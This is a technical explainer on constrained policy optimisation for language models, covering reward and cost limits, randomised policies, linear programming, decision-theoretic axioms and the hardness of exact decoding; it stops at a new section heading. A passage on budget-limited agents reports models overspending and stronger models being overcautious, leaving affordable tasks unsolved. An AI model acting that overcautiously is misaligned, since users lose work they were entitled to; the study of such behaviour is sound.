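# Choosing a language model's policy to maximise expected reward under an expected cost limit

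## The decision problem and its terms

Constrained policy optimisation for language models means making a model's responses as useful as possible while keeping their harm, error or expense under a set limit. A language model is a program that produces text, and it may respond to the same medical question with a refusal, a careful general answer, or a detailed answer containing mistakes. People who train or deploy such a model therefore tend to consider two numbers for each response, one for its usefulness and one for its damage. The constrained problem maximises the first and limits the second, though the two could also be combined into a single score. Engineers worked out the mathematics for communication networks long before anyone applied it to language models.

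### How a language model arrives at a response

A language model starts from a context, written x, which is all the input it receives before responding. This is usually the user's prompt, but it can also include earlier conversation, documents, or instructions from whoever runs the service. The response is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary and to a special end symbol. The surrounding software draws one of these at random according to those probabilities. If it draws a token, it adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws the end symbol, the response is complete.

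To find the probability of a whole response, one multiplies the probabilities of its steps. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, set this out for a response y made of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ:

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁) × p(end | y)

The bar means "given", and when there is a prompt x, every factor also depends on it. Suppose the response is the word "Yes" followed by a full stop. If "Yes" has probability 0.5, the full stop after it 0.8, and the end symbol after that 0.9, then the whole response has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Every possible response gets a probability in this way, so the model defines a distribution over complete responses even though it only produces probabilities for the next token. The user sees one draw from that distribution. *Formal Aspects of Language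 Modeling* (2023) sets out an exception, in which some sets of next-token probabilities "leak" probability to text that never ends, and the probabilities of the finite responses then add up to less than one. Developers normally cap the length of a response, which prevents this.

This distribution is the model's policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each context, written π(a|x). Here an action is a complete response. Researchers sometimes divide the response into smaller actions. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which each token is an action and the context is the prompt plus the unfinished text. For one question and one answer, treating the whole response as the action is simpler, and it suits the usual case in which a score arrives only when the response is finished. It also makes the problem a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which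 each prompt is treated separately and one action determines the outcome.

Because the last step is a random draw, a model can refuse a prompt once and fully answer the same prompt later, without any change to the model. Controlling what a model does therefore requires accounting for this randomness.

### Reward, cost, threshold and expectation

The reward r(x,a) measures how well response a serves the goal in context x. The cost c(x,a), which some researchers call the loss, measures how much harm, error or expense the response brings. The threshold d, also called the budget or risk tolerance, is the highest cost allowed. It has the same unit as the cost, such as dollars, tokens or the share of false statements. A response or policy is feasible if it satisfies the limit in question.

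A program can calculate some of these numbers, such as token counts and total prices. Helpfulness and harm need judgement, and because people can't judge every response, developers train other networks to imitate the judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes the basic procedure. Developers start with a language model that can follow users' questions, collect people's preferences between responses, and fit a reward model to those preferences. They then sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high scores more likely. A cost model is the same kind of network, trained to estimate cost.

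An expectation is an average weighted by probability. For any quantity f that depends on the response, its expectation under a policy is

E[f] = Σ π(a|x) f(a), summed over all responses a.

If a model is equally likely to write 100 or 300 tokens, its expected length is 200 tokens, though it never writes a response of that length. When the prompts vary too, the expectation averages over prompts as well as responses. A probability is a special case of an expectation. If f is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, then E[f] is the probability that the model produces a harmful response.

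The remaining term is the reference policy. Developers usually make a new policy by changing an existing model, and they usually keep the new policy close to the old one. A statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the usual method, a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Papers differ on whether the reference policy must be safe. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, started with a small model called Alpaca-7B, partly because it produced both harmful and harmless responses, which made any improvement easier to see. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, require a reference policy whose expected cost is already within the limit.

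### The ideal rule

With these terms, the rule that one would like a model to follow fits on a line:

choose a to maximise r(x,a) subject to c(x,a) ≤ d.

In words: discard every response that costs more than d, and take the one with the highest reward from what is left. The condition applies to each response separately, which makes it a pointwise constraint. (Most work on language models puts the limit on the policy's average cost instead, an expected-cost constraint.)

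The rule has an answer only if at least one response is feasible. A refusal is normally feasible under a limit on harmful content, and buying nothing is feasible under a limit on spending.

The rule also uses rewards only to rank the responses, so doubling or squaring a set of positive rewards would leave the choice unchanged. It uses cost only to sort responses into allowed and forbidden. With a threshold of 0.2, a response with a cost of 0.19 is as acceptable as one with a cost of zero, while a response with a cost of 0.21 is as unacceptable as one with a cost of 0.9. This is sometimes crude, but it follows from having a limit.

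### A limit is different from a second term in the score

An alternative to a cost limit is to subtract the cost from the reward, with some weight w, and maximise r(x,a) − w × c(x,a). This is a different problem, because a large enough reward can offset the cost. With w = 10, a response with reward 20 and cost 1 scores 10, so it beats a harmless response with reward 9. A cost threshold of 0.2 would rule out the costly response even if its reward were 2,000.

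Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, base their case for constraints in deep learning mainly on the principle that a solution that violates a requirement is inadmissible, however well it does on the objective. They give the example of a language model that must produce no unsafe responses. If its developers turn this requirement into a weighted penalty, training may yield a model that produces a few unsafe responses in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, a trade that nobody specified. They also argue, rightly it seems, that constraints improve accountability. A threshold states a limit that other people can check the model against, and they can see when it is raised. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning.

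The weighted sum can still be the right choice. Ramirez and colleagues restrict their argument to non-negotiable requirements and accept that a penalty may suit a soft preference better. If a company would accept slightly more harm for much more usefulness, a weight describes its preferences more accurately than a threshold does.

The formula used in training can differ from the stated aim. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety training that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The stated aim is to maximise helpfulness subject to the constraints of the safety policy. The training reward, however, is helpfulness multiplied by safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A borderline violation with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.6 therefore earns 0.54, more than the 0.50 earned by a fully compliant response with helpfulness 0.5. The formula acts like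 a limit only for severe violations, which have safety 0 and earn nothing however helpful they are.

### Three uses

Most people think first of using the cost to limit harmful content. Dai and colleagues take helpfulness as the reward and harmfulness as the cost, and they train a separate model for each from human judgements. Their raters mark a response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. One of their prompts, which asks how to become a serial killer, shows why two models are needed. A complete, well-organised answer would be more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. A rater who had to give one overall preference would mix the two judgements in proportions that nobody could recover later.

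In medical question answering, the cost can be falsehood. Prinster and colleagues study how to keep a new policy within a risk limit from its first deployment. They use a set of medical answers that a language model has split into single claims, and a filter drops the claims with low confidence scores. The cost is the share of the remaining claims that are false, and the usefulness is the share of the true claims that the filter keeps. Dropping every claim would remove the true claims along with the false ones, so neither number is much use alone.

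The cost may also be the time and computing power a response uses. LACONIC, the training method of Liu and colleagues, measures this cost in tokens, because models trained to reason step by step often write far more than they need. They trained a small mathematics model with an average budget of 2,000 tokens per response. Over four sets of test problems, the average response length fell from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell only slightly, from 51.1 to 50.3 per cent. The average length on the test problems was still above the budget, so a limit imposed in training need not hold on new prompts.

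Spending can be limited in a similar way when a model can call paid services, such as a feed of financial data. An analyst who has a model research hundreds of stocks a day might set a spending limit for each stock. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives each task a fixed budget and each call a price. In its tests, strong models often overspent even with the limit in the prompt and an update on the budget after every call, largely because they kept retrying calls that had failed. The stronger reasoning models kept to the budget more often, but only by being too cautious, and they left tasks unsolved that the budget would have covered.

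### Where the formulation comes from

The formulation comes from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complicated systems well. Its standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process, in which a controller takes an action and receives a reward, and the system moves at random to a new state that depends on the old state and the action. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs and limits the expected total of each. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The book's publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, who minimises one cost while keeping others under fixed bounds. These quantities are typically delay, loss and throughput.

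Communication networks show most clearly why the bounds are needed. Altman explains in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* that newer networks had to carry voice, video and data together, each with its own needs. Some offered users contracts that guaranteed limits on delay and lost data for the whole session. An excellent average score across all the network's aims is of little use to a caller with such a contract if the delay on the call exceeds the guaranteed limit.

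Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from trial and reward, later applied the same mathematics to robots, vehicles and medical treatment. They call this branch safe reinforcement learning, and according to Kushwaha and colleagues, the constrained Markov decision process has become its prevailing framework. Kushwaha and colleagues also describe stricter limits that must hold at every step. For example, a robot arm may suffer permanent damage if it exceeds its permitted torque even once, so a limit on the average is not enough. In 2023, Dai and colleagues extended this work to language models by combining safe reinforcement learning with training on human preferences, to their knowledge for the first time.

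### An example with three responses

Suppose a user asks a reasonable question that touches on something risky, and only three responses are possible. Response A is a refusal, response B is a cautious answer that gives only general guidance, and response C is a fully detailed answer. Real models have many more options, but these three are close to the kinds of response that Yuan and colleagues train for: a refusal that points to alternatives, a high-level answer within safety limits, and a direct answer. The threshold is d = 0.2.

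| Response | Reward r(x,a) | Cost c(x,a) | Cost at most 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refusal | 1 | 0 | yes |
| B: cautious answer | 4 | 0.1 | yes |
| C: full answer | 10 | 0.5 | no |

C has by far the highest reward, but its cost of 0.5 is over the threshold, so it is excluded. B has a reward of 4 and A has a reward of 1, so the ideal rule selects B.

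## From choosing an action to choosing a policy

The ideal rule selects response B every time the same prompt arrives, but training can change only the probabilities of a model's responses. Developers therefore state the constrained problem in terms of a policy, which usually changes what the cost limit applies to. The limit first applies to each response, then to the average cost of responses to one prompt, and finally to the average cost over all prompts.

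### A limit on each response

The starting point is the pointwise rule:

maximise r(x,a) over all responses a, subject to c(x,a) ≤ d.

This protects every user, since nobody receives a response that costs more than d. The drawback is that B costs only 0.1, half of the permitted 0.2, and the rule cannot use the rest to increase reward.

For a policy, the same requirement means π(a|x) must be zero for every response whose cost exceeds d. The policy can still choose at random among the permitted responses, but this doesn't increase the highest expected reward it can achieve, because an average of rewards can't exceed the highest of them. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) makes the same point about many-step decisions with a limit at every step.

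### A limit on the average for one prompt

Now keep the prompt x fixed and treat the whole distribution over responses as the thing to choose:

maximise Σ π(a|x) r(x,a) subject to Σ π(a|x) c(x,a) ≤ d.

Both sums run over all responses, and the probabilities are at least zero and add up to one. In the example, a policy can give B with probability 0.75 and C with probability 0.25. Its expected cost is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2, which equals the limit, and its expected reward is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.5, compared with 4 for the best single response within the limit.

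The gain depends on both the looser limit and the random choice. For a single prompt, a policy that always gives the same response has an average cost equal to the cost of that response, so without randomness the looser limit would not increase the expected reward.

The policy no longer guarantees that each response stays within the cost limit. One user in four now receives C, which has a cost of 0.5. The best policy also depends on how much the rewards differ, while the pointwise rule uses only their order. If B had a reward of 2 instead of 4, the order would be the same and the pointwise rule would still select B. Under the average limit, however, the best policy would never give the cautious answer. It would refuse with probability 0.6 and give the full answer with probability 0.4, for an expected reward of 4.6. This is a concern for developers who trust their reward model to rank responses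 but not to measure how much better one is than another.

Researchers accept these losses because the stricter limit can reduce reward substantially. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, study both limits for a learner that doesn't know the rewards and costs in advance. They argue that a limit on each action is often restrictive and makes strategies too conservative, so they move to a limit in expectation.

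### A limit on the average over all prompts

The last change is to average over prompts as well:

maximise E[r(x,a)] subject to E[c(x,a)] ≤ d,

where x is a prompt drawn from the traffic that the model receives and a is a response drawn from π(a|x). This is the expected-cost constraint in its usual form. Prinster and colleagues state the goal of their agent this way, and Dai and colleagues arrive at it after starting from a limit on every response.

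Suppose half of the traffic is the prompt from the example and the other half is a second prompt. The second prompt has two possible responses, a cautious one with reward 3 and cost 0.1 and a full one with reward 5 and cost 0.5. The threshold is still 0.2.

| The limit applies to | First prompt | Second prompt | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each response | B | cautious | 3.5 | 0.1 |
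| the average for each prompt | B 75%, C 25% | cautious 75%, full 25% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| the average over all prompts | B 50%, C 50% | cautious | 5.0 | 0.2 |

Moving from the cautious answer towards the full one gains 1.5 units of reward for every extra 0.1 of cost on the first prompt, but only 0.5 on the second. The best policy under one shared limit therefore uses all the spare cost on the first prompt. If every response to some prompt has a cost above 0.2, perhaps because even a refusal does harm, no policy can satisfy either of the stricter limits, but one may still satisfy the shared limit on average cost.

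In exchange, the limit no longer holds for each prompt. The expected cost on the first prompt is now 0.3, and the policy is feasible only because the second prompt's lower cost brings the average within the limit. With real traffic, harmless prompts can offset dangerous ones in the same way. Whether the policy meets the limit also depends on the mix of prompts. If the first prompt grows from half of the traffic to three quarters, the average cost of the same policy rises to 0.25, which is over the limit.

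This dependence is a general feature of constrained problems. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by the reinforcement learning researcher Csaba Szepesvári, explains that an ordinary Markov decision process has a deterministic policy (one that never randomises) that is best for every distribution of starting situations, but a constrained one may have no policy that is best for all of them.

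### Why the best reward can only rise

Each change enlarges the set of policies to choose from. If a policy satisfies the pointwise constraint, every response it can give costs at most d, so its average cost for each prompt is also at most d. Any policy that meets this per-prompt limit also meets the overall limit, because the overall cost is an average of the per-prompt costs.

A policy can satisfy the average limit but violate the pointwise constraint. For example, the policy that gives B three times in four satisfies the average limit for its prompt but sometimes gives C, which the pointwise constraint forbids.

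The average reward in the table never falls from one row to the next, because each row takes the maximum over a set that contains the previous row's set. It can stay the same, though. If C had a reward of 3 instead of 10, it wouldn't be worth its cost, and the best policy for the first prompt would be to give B every time under any of the three limits.

### The best policy as a point on a line

The one-prompt case can be drawn on a graph with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. A is at (0, 1), B at (0.1, 4) and C at (0.5, 10). A policy that mixes two responses lies on the straight line between their points, at a position that depends on the probabilities. A policy that mixes all three lies inside the triangle. Together, the possible policies cover the whole triangle and nothing outside it.

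The cost limit is a vertical line at 0.2. The feasible policies are the part of the triangle on or to the left of this line, and the best one is the highest point of that part. It can't be inside the triangle, because moving straight up from any interior point adds reward at the same cost. At cost 0.2, the upper edge is the line from B to C, which rises 15 units of reward per unit of cost. Moving along it from B, at cost 0.1, to the limit adds 1.5 units of reward, for a total of 5.5. The line from A to C is lower, with a reward of 4.6 at the same cost.

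The lines are straight because both expectations are linear in the probabilities. The rewards and costs are fixed numbers, and the expected reward is a sum in which each of them appears once, multiplied by the probability of its response. If a policy is an even mixture of two others, its expected reward is halfway between theirs, and so is its expected cost. With finitely many prompts and responses, the problem is then a linear programme, meaning a maximisation in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. For the example it reads:

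maximise p_A + 4p_B + 10p_C
subject to 0.1p_B + 0.5p_C ≤ 0.2 and p_A + p_B + p_C = 1, with no probability below zero.

If a linear programme like this has a solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region. This one has four corners: always A (reward 1), always B (reward 4), the mixture of A and C (4.6) and the mixture of B and C (5.5). The best policy is therefore the mixture of B and C. The problem is linear in the probabilities, but not in the parameters of the neural network that produces them.

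Without randomness, only the three points themselves are available, of which A and B are feasible. Szepesvári shows that in some problems, requiring a deterministic policy can reduce expected reward by as much as the difference between the best and worst policies. Constraints also change the learning problem. Carlsson, Basu and colleagues (2023), in *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints*, study how to identify the best policy from trials. The usual task is to find the single best action, but under linear constraints the best policy can be a mixture of actions, so the learner also has to find the right proportions.

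### How many random choices are enough

An optimal policy needs to mix very few responses. At a corner of the feasible region, the number of responses with positive probability is at most the number of constraints, not counting the requirement that probabilities be non-negative. One prompt with one cost limit has two constraints, the limit and the requirement that the probabilities add up to one, so a mixture of two responses is enough however many thousands are possible. With m cost limits, m + 1 responses are enough.

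The same counting argument applies to many prompts. With n prompts and one overall limit there are n + 1 constraints, so some best policy uses at most n + 1 responses across all prompts. Each prompt needs at least one response, so at most one prompt has a second and needs a random choice between the two. In the last row of the table, for example, only the first prompt has a mixture.

The classical version of this result covers many-step decisions. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K limits on long-run average cost, a policy never needs to randomise in more than K states, and that a linear programme finds such a policy. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives a similar bound when later rewards count for less. With M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy that never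 randomises.

An operator can also randomise just once, at the start. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) describes optimal solutions that, for W constraints, choose once at random among W + 1 deterministic policies, each differing from the next in exactly one state. In the two-prompt example, an operator could toss a coin on launch day between always giving B to the first prompt and always giving C. The expected cost is still 0.2, but the actual average would be either 0.1 or 0.3 for the life of the service, depending on the toss. An operator who draws afresh for each request can expect the average to settle near 0.2. Most operators would surely care about this difference, but the constraint doesn't capture it because it limits only the expected cost.

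When the traffic is varied enough, even the single random choice is unnecessary. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) covers problems in which no single situation has a positive probability, as when situations vary along a continuous scale. It proves that for every policy in such a problem, some deterministic policy has exactly the same expected rewards and costs. Feinberg and Piunovskiy credit the one-step case to earlier work by Dvoretzky and colleagues. The differences between situations can take the place of chance. If a million slightly different prompts all have the rewards and costs of the example, an operator can give C to a quarter of them and B to the rest, always treating a given prompt the same way.

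Prompts are pieces of text and do not vary continuously, so the theorem doesn't apply exactly. But if the one prompt that needs a random choice makes up a millionth of the traffic, always giving it the lower-cost response loses almost no expected reward. For a large service, the higher reward comes mainly from allowing a higher cost on some prompts than on others.

### Whether it is rational to gamble on the full answer

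For a single user, the mixed policy looks strange. It gives C a quarter of the time, even though C is over the limit and B is available and within it.

The case for doing so rests on the number of decisions. Suppose a service receives the prompt 1,000 times a day and the cost is something that adds up, such as hours of support work. A limit of 0.2 per request then allows 200 hours a day. Always giving B uses 100 hours and earns a total reward of 4,000. The mixed policy uses about 200 hours and earns about 5,500. If the operator cares only about the totals, always giving B wastes half of the allowance. Pacchiano and colleagues give the example of a company that sends notifications to its app's users. The reward is how much customers use the app, the cost depends on the chance that they get tired of the notifications and opt out, and the company wants to keep its losses below a threshold. The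 opt-out rate is already an average over customers, so an average limit fits the company's goal.

Another argument for the gamble is that a cost often stands for a probability. A cost of 0.5, for instance, may mean a 50% chance that the response harms the user. B is then a gamble as well, with a 10% chance of harm, and the pointwise rule accepts it. The rule would also accept a fourth response, D, with a reward of 5.5 and a 20% chance of harm. But a user about to receive a draw from the mixed policy has the same chance of harm and the same expected reward as a user about to receive D, so it seems inconsistent to approve of one and forbid the other. The stricter of the two limits that Pacchiano and colleagues study also involves an average of this sort, since each action has a random cost and the limit applies to its mean.

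The best reply is that the two cases differ after the draw. Once the draw has produced C, the operator's software holds a response with a known cost of 0.5, and it could still discard it and send B. It can't do the same with D, because nobody can tell beforehand which users D will harm. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* describes the same difficulty in many-step problems, where mixing a safe action with an unsafe one brings the average at one step within the limit, but the limit is then violated at the next step if the unsafe action was drawn. An operator who checked every response against the limit before sending it would discard every C and be left with B. Only an operator willing to send responses known to be over the limit can therefore get the reward of 5.5. If the cost is an injury, this is hard to justify to the injured person, since sending B to three other people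 didn't make that person any safer.

There is also a practical objection. Szepesvári remarks that it is often too hard to persuade people to accept randomisation. If a website chooses at random what each visitor sees, people will ask who is accountable and why they saw what they saw. Pseudorandom numbers would make the outcome reproducible, but they wouldn't answer those questions. A deterministic split of the prompts does somewhat better, because although some users still receive C, there can at least be a reason why one prompt gets the full answer and another doesn't.

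The gamble is rational if 0.2 limits a total that no particular person bears, and the pointwise rule is then wasteful. But if 0.2 is the most risk any one user should face from a response, a low average doesn't make up for exceeding it. A developer has to decide which limit is meant before choosing the formula, since 0.2 could be used for either.

### Constraints and the axioms of expected utility

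John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms if and only if the person ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. These axioms are decision theory's standard test of whether such preferences are coherent. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) apply the test to the idea that every goal amounts to maximising a single reward signal, and they find that constrained goals can violate the axioms.

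Suppose someone prefers any policy within the cost limit to any policy over it, and ranks the policies within the limit by expected reward. These preferences are consistent with two of the axioms, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that the person can compare any two gambles. Transitivity means that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C.

Under the independence axiom, someone who prefers one outcome to another should still prefer it when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third outcome. The preferences in the example violate this. The person prefers B to C because C is over the limit. A policy that gives B three times in four and C otherwise differs from B for certain only in the one case in four where it gives C, so the axiom requires the person to prefer B for certain. But the person prefers the mixture, the same policy that made the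 looser limit attractive, because its expected reward is 5.5 rather than 4.

No choice of utilities could fix this, because the expected utility of a mixture of B and C always lies between the utilities of B and C. A person who maximises expected utility therefore never strictly prefers the mixture to both, and is at most indifferent. With the score r − 15c, for example, B, C and every mixture of them get 2.5.

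Continuity fails too. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains this axiom as requiring that our valuation of a lottery change smoothly as its probabilities vary. More exactly, if you rank three gambles from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst should be exactly as good to you as the middle one. Let the best be the mixed policy with reward 5.5, the middle one B, and the worst C. The mixed policy is already at the cost limit, so adding any chance of C makes it infeasible and therefore worse than B. With no added chance of C, it is better than B, so no mixture is exactly as good as B. Bowling and colleagues show both failures in their own example, an environment with two actions and four possible histories.

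One can extend the ideal rule to gambles by ranking policies first by the probability that a response breaks the pointwise limit, and using expected reward only to break ties. This ranking satisfies independence, because both of its criteria are simple averages, but it violates continuity. Bowling and colleagues note that Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 to extend the theory to utilities with several dimensions. In this respect, moving from the pointwise rule to an average limit loses some coherence as well as some protection.

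The axioms count against the cost limit only if the limit is supposed to express what the decision-maker values. Spending within its income doesn't make a household's preferences incoherent, since the income only determines what it can buy. Similarly, if a regulator sets the cost limit, the developer can simply maximise expected reward over the policies the limit allows.

### When more information lowers the reward

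In the 1970s, operations researchers found a related puzzle in problems that limit the probability of a bad outcome. In ordinary decision theory, free information never has negative value, because one can always ignore it. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* gives an example in which information does have negative value, and perfect information is worth even less than a sample.

Such a case is easy to build for a language model. Suppose that one user in five is malicious, that a full answer has reward 10 and does harm only if the user is malicious, and that a refusal has reward 1 and does no harm. The chance of harm must not exceed 0.2. A model that can't tell the users apart can give everyone the full answer, for an expected reward of 10. If the model has a detector that flags half of the malicious users and nobody else, and the limit applies to each user given the detector's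 output, it must refuse the flagged users, and its expected reward falls to 9.1. With a perfect detector, it must refuse all the malicious users, and its expected reward falls to 8.2.

The puzzle started a long dispute. One proposed solution was to add a utility function, but *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* objects that this produces a different problem, so the original example still holds. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* goes further and calls the whole approach "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" compared with models that include the corrective action taken after a bad outcome and its cost.

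The paradox is less damaging than it looks, at least in the detector example, because the detectors reduce harm. The chance of harm falls from 0.2 to 0.1 with the weaker detector and to zero with the perfect one. The information appears worthless only because the reward doesn't count harm avoided below the limit. The loss of reward also disappears if the limit applies to the average over all users, since the model may then ignore the detector and answer as before. But it would then give the full answer to people whom the detector has correctly identified as malicious.

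## Why the best action cannot be computed exactly

The linear programme for the example has three unknowns, one probability for each response. For a real model, it would have one for every text the model can produce, which is too many to list. Some problems with equally many possibilities have quick exact solutions, but no quick exact method is known for finding a language model's best response in general. Limiting the average cost makes some hard problems easy, but usually not those that involve free text.

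### How many responses there are

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible responses of 100 tokens, which is roughly a paragraph. A computer that had scored a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^36. Without a limit on length, the set of responses is infinite.

There are fewer real choices than this number, since most of these sequences are gibberish and many are the same text divided differently. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that the language model Llama 2 normally receives the word "Tokens" as "Tok" and "ens", but could also receive it as "Tok", "en" and "s". They count more than 10^267 ways to divide their paper's abstract. But even if only one sequence in 10^400 were a sensible and distinct text, 10^70 would remain.

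### Why size alone proves nothing

A road map with a few hundred junctions also has an enormous number of routes between two towns, but a navigation program can quickly find the shortest one without listing them all. For each junction, it keeps only the shortest way of getting there, because a longer way to the same junction can't be part of the shortest journey.

The same trick works for simple language models such as bigram models, in which each token's probability depends only on the token before it. For each position and each token that could stand there, a program needs to keep only the most probable sequence ending in that token. Any continuation is equally likely after all sequences with that ending, so adding the same continuation can't make a less probable sequence overtake the most probable one. For 100 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes about 100 × 50,000 ×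 50,000 = 2.5 × 10^11 multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a few minutes.

Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, explain why this trick fails for modern language models. It needs a small summary of the past, but the next token can depend on the whole preceding text. "She rowed to the bank" and "She owed money to the bank" end in the same three words but continue differently. A program can't discard the less probable sentence, because that sentence may have the more probable continuation.

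This rules out only one method, and somebody might still find a faster one. Computer scientists therefore show that any fast method would also give a fast solution to a problem for which nobody has yet found one.

### A logic puzzle inside a language model

The usual choice for such arguments is satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a formula whose variables can be true or false, and the question is whether some assignment of values makes the whole formula true. Take

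(v₁ or v₂) and (not v₁ or v₃) and (not v₂ or not v₃).

With 1 for true and 0 for false, the assignments 010 and 101 satisfy the formula, and the other six do not. Checking one assignment is quick, but m variables have 2^m assignments, and no known method is fast on every formula.

SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a way to solve it quickly would give a way to solve every problem in NP quickly. SAT is NP-hard, so any problem is also NP-hard if a way to solve it quickly would give a way to solve SAT quickly.

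Pachet and Roy use this to prove that finding a model's most probable complete sequence is NP-hard. From a formula with m variables they build a language model with five tokens: 0, 1, two fillers b₀ and b₁, and the end symbol. It has these probabilities:

| Position | If the assignment satisfies the formula | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to m | 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2 | 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2 |
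| m + 1 | end symbol, with probability 1 | b₀ or b₁, each with probability 1/2 |
| m + 2 | (already finished) | end symbol, with probability 1 |
| Complete sequence | 2^-m | 2^-(m+1) |

The first m tokens give a random assignment, and each assignment has probability 2^-m. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the response ends there and keeps that probability. Otherwise the filler token splits the probability equally between two sequences. For the formula above, m is 3, so the two satisfying assignments have probability 0.125 each, and the other six produce twelve sequences with probability 0.0625 each.

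If any assignment satisfies the formula, every most probable sequence contains one that does. If none does, every complete sequence has probability 2^-(m+1). Given a program that always finds a most probable sequence, we could therefore solve SAT by running it on this model and checking whether token m + 1 is the end symbol. Building the model from the formula takes little time because computing its probabilities requires little more than evaluating the formula.

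Using this model in the ordinary way is easy. Anyone can sample from it, or compute the probability of a given response, in moments.

The hardness doesn't depend on using a model that nobody would train, or on token probabilities of exactly zero or one, which real models never give. Geh and colleagues encode SAT with probabilities such as 0.9 and 0.025, and prove that finding the most probable way to divide a given text into tokens is NP-hard. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, prove that finding the most probable response is NP-hard even for a very simple class of models, which compute each token's probability from a weighted sum of features of the text. In their construction, the most probable response gives the split of a network's points into two groups that has the most links between the groups, and finding this split is another well-known NP-hard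 problem.

The problem can be even harder when responses have no length limit. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) studies an older kind of language model that can imitate any computer program. Chen and colleagues build one that has a response with probability above 0.12 exactly when the imitated program eventually stops. No method can tell for every program whether it will stop, so no method can always tell whether such a response exists. If the model gives endless text zero probability, a program can find the most probable response by listing responses until the remaining probability is too small for a more probable one. But the paper shows that this response can be longer than any bound one could compute in advance.

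### Drawing only from the allowed responses

Instead of seeking the best response, a developer might sample from the existing model, conditional on the response's cost being at most the limit d. Sampling this way token by token requires knowing, at each step, how likely each possible next token is to lead to a response within the limit.

Pachet and Roy show that even a simple condition on length makes this hard. For the model built from a formula, the condition is that the response must be exactly m + 1 tokens long, counting the end symbol. Only satisfying assignments have this length, so the probability of meeting the condition is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^m, which is 2/8, or 0.25, in the example. Anyone who could compute this probability exactly for every such model could count the solutions of every formula. The class of such counting problems is called #P (pronounced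 "sharp P"), and computing the probability is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in that class. Counting is at least as hard as SAT, because a count above zero means a solution exists.

Sampling complete responses until one meets the condition still gives an exact draw. The average number of attempts is one divided by the condition's probability. For a formula with 100 variables and a single solution, this is 2^100, or about 10^30.

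If the response must start with certain words, the model can simply continue from them. A required ending or an exact number of syllables is harder to meet, because it depends on text that the model hasn't yet produced. Pachet and Roy connect this with the way language models often write lines of verse that are one syllable too long or almost rhyme.

Limits on harm add a further difficulty because harm rarely depends on particular words. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a ban on a phrase with a limit on toxicity. A program can turn the ban into a compact diagram of all the permitted texts. But toxicity is assessed by a neural network from the whole text, and turning even a single neuron into such a diagram is NP-hard. The paper's method samples a response and builds a simpler distribution around it, in which the tokens are independent.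 It computes the expected features of a text exactly under that distribution, then uses them to estimate the chance of meeting the condition. In tests on toxicity, sentiment and topic, the responses met the condition with a probability above 95%. That may be good enough for many uses, but the calculation is exact only for the simpler distribution, which approximates the original model.

### From probable responses to rewarding ones

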